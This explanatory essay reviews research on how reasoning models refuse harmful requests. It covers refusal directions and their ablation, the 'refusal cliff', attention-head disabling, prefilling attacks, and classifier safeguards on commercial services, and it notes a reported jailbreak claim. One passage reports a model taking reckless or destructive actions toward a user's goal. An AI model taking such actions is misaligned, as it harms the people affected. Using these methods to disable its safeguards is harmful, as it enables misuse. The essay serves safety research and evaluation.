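Whether a reasoning model refuses could be determined before it starts to reason, during the reasoning, or as it moves on to the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) looked for this point in four open models. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, learned to reason by *distillation*, which means imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, learned through reinforcement learning that included explicit safety training.

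For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, each model wrote five chains of reasoning and then five replies to each chain. A judge scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. In all four models, scores varied less among replies to the same chain than among replies across all five chains. If a model had decided how to respond before reasoning, the variation should have been the same.

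Part of that drop is a by-product of the measure. If only one of the 25 replies complies, the standard deviation of all the scores is about 0.20. The standard deviation within a chain is 0.4 for the chain containing that reply and zero for the other four, which averages 0.08. The measure falls by more than half, even though one compliant reply is no evidence that the reasoning mattered.

The better evidence comes from prompts where about half the replies complied, but replies that followed the same chain of reasoning almost always agreed. If each reply had a 0.5 probability of complying regardless of the reasoning, the replies would agree within all five chains for only about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from that point.

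In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was usually settled within the first few sentences of reasoning, and often after the first, whereas in gpt-oss-20b it developed gradually over the whole chain of thought. For one request, the Llama model refused consistently when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking the question, but its average score was 0.98 when the reasoning began by trying to work out the answer. In the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, these openings averaged 0.13 and 1.00, respectively. No simple rule about wording explains the difference, because another opening that tried to work out the answer averaged only 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model.

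On these prompts, the distilled Llama model is still shallow in position, because the first sentence of its reasoning has much the same influence as the refusal prefix in a chat model. The prompts are not typical, since the researchers chose ones where the outcome depended on the reasoning. The researchers suspect that distilled models copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. If so, findings from small distilled models may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size, so comparing them can't confirm this.

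### Refusal directions in models that reason

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions in two ways, by averaging activations over the marker tokens at the end of the prompt and by averaging over all the reasoning tokens. Directional ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

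The method may understate how much one direction can affect refusal. It averaged over many positions, which could give a poorer estimate than the single best position, which Arditi and colleagues searched for. It also scored unfinished replies as zero, so a damaged model that never finished its answer counted as refusing.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the written reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses and subtracted a refusal direction under several conditions.

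| Reasoning | Direction subtracted during the reply | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning, kept fixed | Yes | 39–43% |
| No reasoning | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written with the direction subtracted | Yes | 94% |
| The same new reasoning, reused | No | 48% |

Intervening on the model's activations has less effect on the reply when the reasoning leads to a refusal, and compliant reasoning makes the model comply about half the time even without the intervention. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the activations and the reasoning, so these models are more robust to changes in activations alone.

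But 94% is about as high as researchers usually get with chat models. A single direction was enough to disable most refusals once it could also influence the reasoning. People who alter an open model's weights also alter its reasoning, so the 94% figure is more relevant to them than the 39%. However, the 94% figure comes from only one model, and from the layer where steering worked best.

This model's refusals were also harder to count. In a check against human labels, a search for stock phrases found only 36% of them, while a version of Llama Guard found 84%. Phrase-matching results for reasoning models therefore need particular caution.

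### The refusal cliff

In some models, the problem appears at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on final-token activations to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning or distillation.

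In poorly aligned models, including the distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this the *refusal cliff*. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

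To find the cause, the researchers applied the probe separately to each attention head's contribution at the cliff. A few heads pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models.

The probe's training examples differed in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so the high score may mean only that the model still represented the request as harmful. Disabling the heads provides more convincing evidence because it changed the replies, not just the score.

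When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the cliff became smaller and refusals became more common, whereas Yang and colleagues found that removing the reasoning made compliance more common. The two results are consistent if reasoning strengthens whichever outcome it leads to. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so they removed reasoning that supported refusal, while Yin and colleagues studied models that often ended up complying.

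The cliff was also fairly easy to repair. The researchers trained the models on less than 2% of the available safety data, choosing the examples with the largest gap between the steady score before the cliff and the final score. This reduced the attack success rate on harmful requests to below 5%. As with Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair, the models seem to have needed little new knowledge of what is harmful.

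### Training the reasoning itself

OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* in December 2024. As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account. This could make refusal less dependent on the first few tokens, because the model learns to reach a decision over many. When Nguyen and colleagues tried reasoning-augmented training on smaller models, attacks succeeded less often than with ordinary supervised training in most tests.

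OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, and the model's gradual decisions are consistent with that aim. Once it finished reasoning, the outcome was almost fixed, with an average standard deviation of 0.003 between replies to the same reasoning chain.

The training didn't remove the other weaknesses, though. Directional ablation still made gpt-oss-20b comply more often, and prefilling also stopped most refusals by gpt-oss models in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Prefilling the answer may leave the model no chance to reason first, in which case training the reasoning would help little.

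### Writing the opening of an answer through a company's interface

Developers use commercial models through a programming interface, and the provider decides what they can control. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to enforce a format, skip introductions or keep a character consistent. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, however, models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error when a request prefills the final answer, while earlier models still accept such requests.

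Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are unnecessary. It doesn't present the change as a safety measure in this guide. It mentions that customers used prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals, and advises them to write clear prompts instead because Claude's refusals have improved.

Other restrictions make it harder to exploit weaknesses that researchers found in open models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject non-default sampling settings. Qi and colleagues had varied these settings to get harmful answers from Llama 2. Claude Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, and developers must send its reasoning blocks back unchanged when they continue a conversation, so an ordinary customer can't swap in different reasoning the way Yang and colleagues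 did.

These restrictions make some attacks harder, but they don't change the model's weights. An error message doesn't show how the model would continue a harmful opening. The restrictions also prevent outsiders from repeating the simplest test of depth. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with prefilling, but Anthropic withdrew the model from its interface in June 2026. Researchers can apply for continued access.

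### Protections outside the model

Companies also run *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and replies for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other areas, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. When a cybersecurity classifier triggers in Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, rather than like the far more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic again used two levels of safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

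The classifiers check requests and also check the model's output as it is written, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through even if the model would have finished it. To a user, this may look like deep refusal. In the API, such a response ends with the status "refusal", so counting these statuses may measure the classifier rather than the model.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover to another model. The model's own refusal is likely to matter much more for harmful requests outside the areas these classifiers cover.

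OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own models, combining trained refusals with classifiers and with later detection and disruption of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added *activation classifiers* to detect cyber abuse. These presumably read the model's internal activity, as Latent Guard does, so this part of the protection doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

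### What the published results measure

Anthropic concludes that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. Its evidence includes tests by its own staff and outside testers. This conclusion is about the whole service, which could remain secure even if the model's own refusal were weak.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of attacks, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers that remain. Then 2% of attacks succeed. If the model lost all its refusal training and the classifier still caught 95%, the success rate would rise to 5%. Someone testing the service would see an increase of three percentage points, even though the model's own failure rate had gone from 40% to 100%.

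This distinction mattered in a dispute in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the hacker's posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards. Even if Anthropic is right about the service, the model may have answered requests it should have refused.

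On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself and attributes it to new training techniques. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra handles difficult harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A general increase in refusals would not explain both improvements.

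Better resistance to jailbreaks could come from deeper refusal, a more reliable refusal prefix, or better recognition of disguised requests. Comparing two complete models also can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. To show how deep the refusal goes, OpenAI would have to report what Astra does when its response has already begun harmfully.

### Open weights and closed models

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the company's classifiers, account checks or restrictions on prefilling. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. Strong results for a closed service therefore don't show that an open model is safe, even if its refusal training is equally good.

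In prefilling tests, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that was at the frontier when it came out, seldom refused once a harmful answer was under way. This suggests that shallowness in token position was not limited to small open models.

Outsiders normally can't compare a closed model with its base model token by token, or search it for a refusal direction, because they don't have access to the full token probabilities or the activations. Yang and colleagues say their test is impossible on proprietary models because companies don't provide the models' unaltered reasoning.

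The companies do have this access, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes analyses of the model's internal activity. These indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it represents those actions as transgressive. This resembles the gap between recognising harm and refusing in smaller models, but it concerns the model's own actions rather than its replies to harmful requests. It also doesn't show whether refusal depends on a single direction.

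A lack of outside measurements on newer closed models is not evidence that their refusal is deep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Results from Llama 2 or an 8-billion-parameter distilled model also don't show that refusal in the newer closed models is shallow, because the newer models' size and training are so different. A developer could provide much better evidence by turning off the classifiers and reporting how often the model refuses after harmful openings of different lengths, and how often it refuses when its refusal direction is removed.
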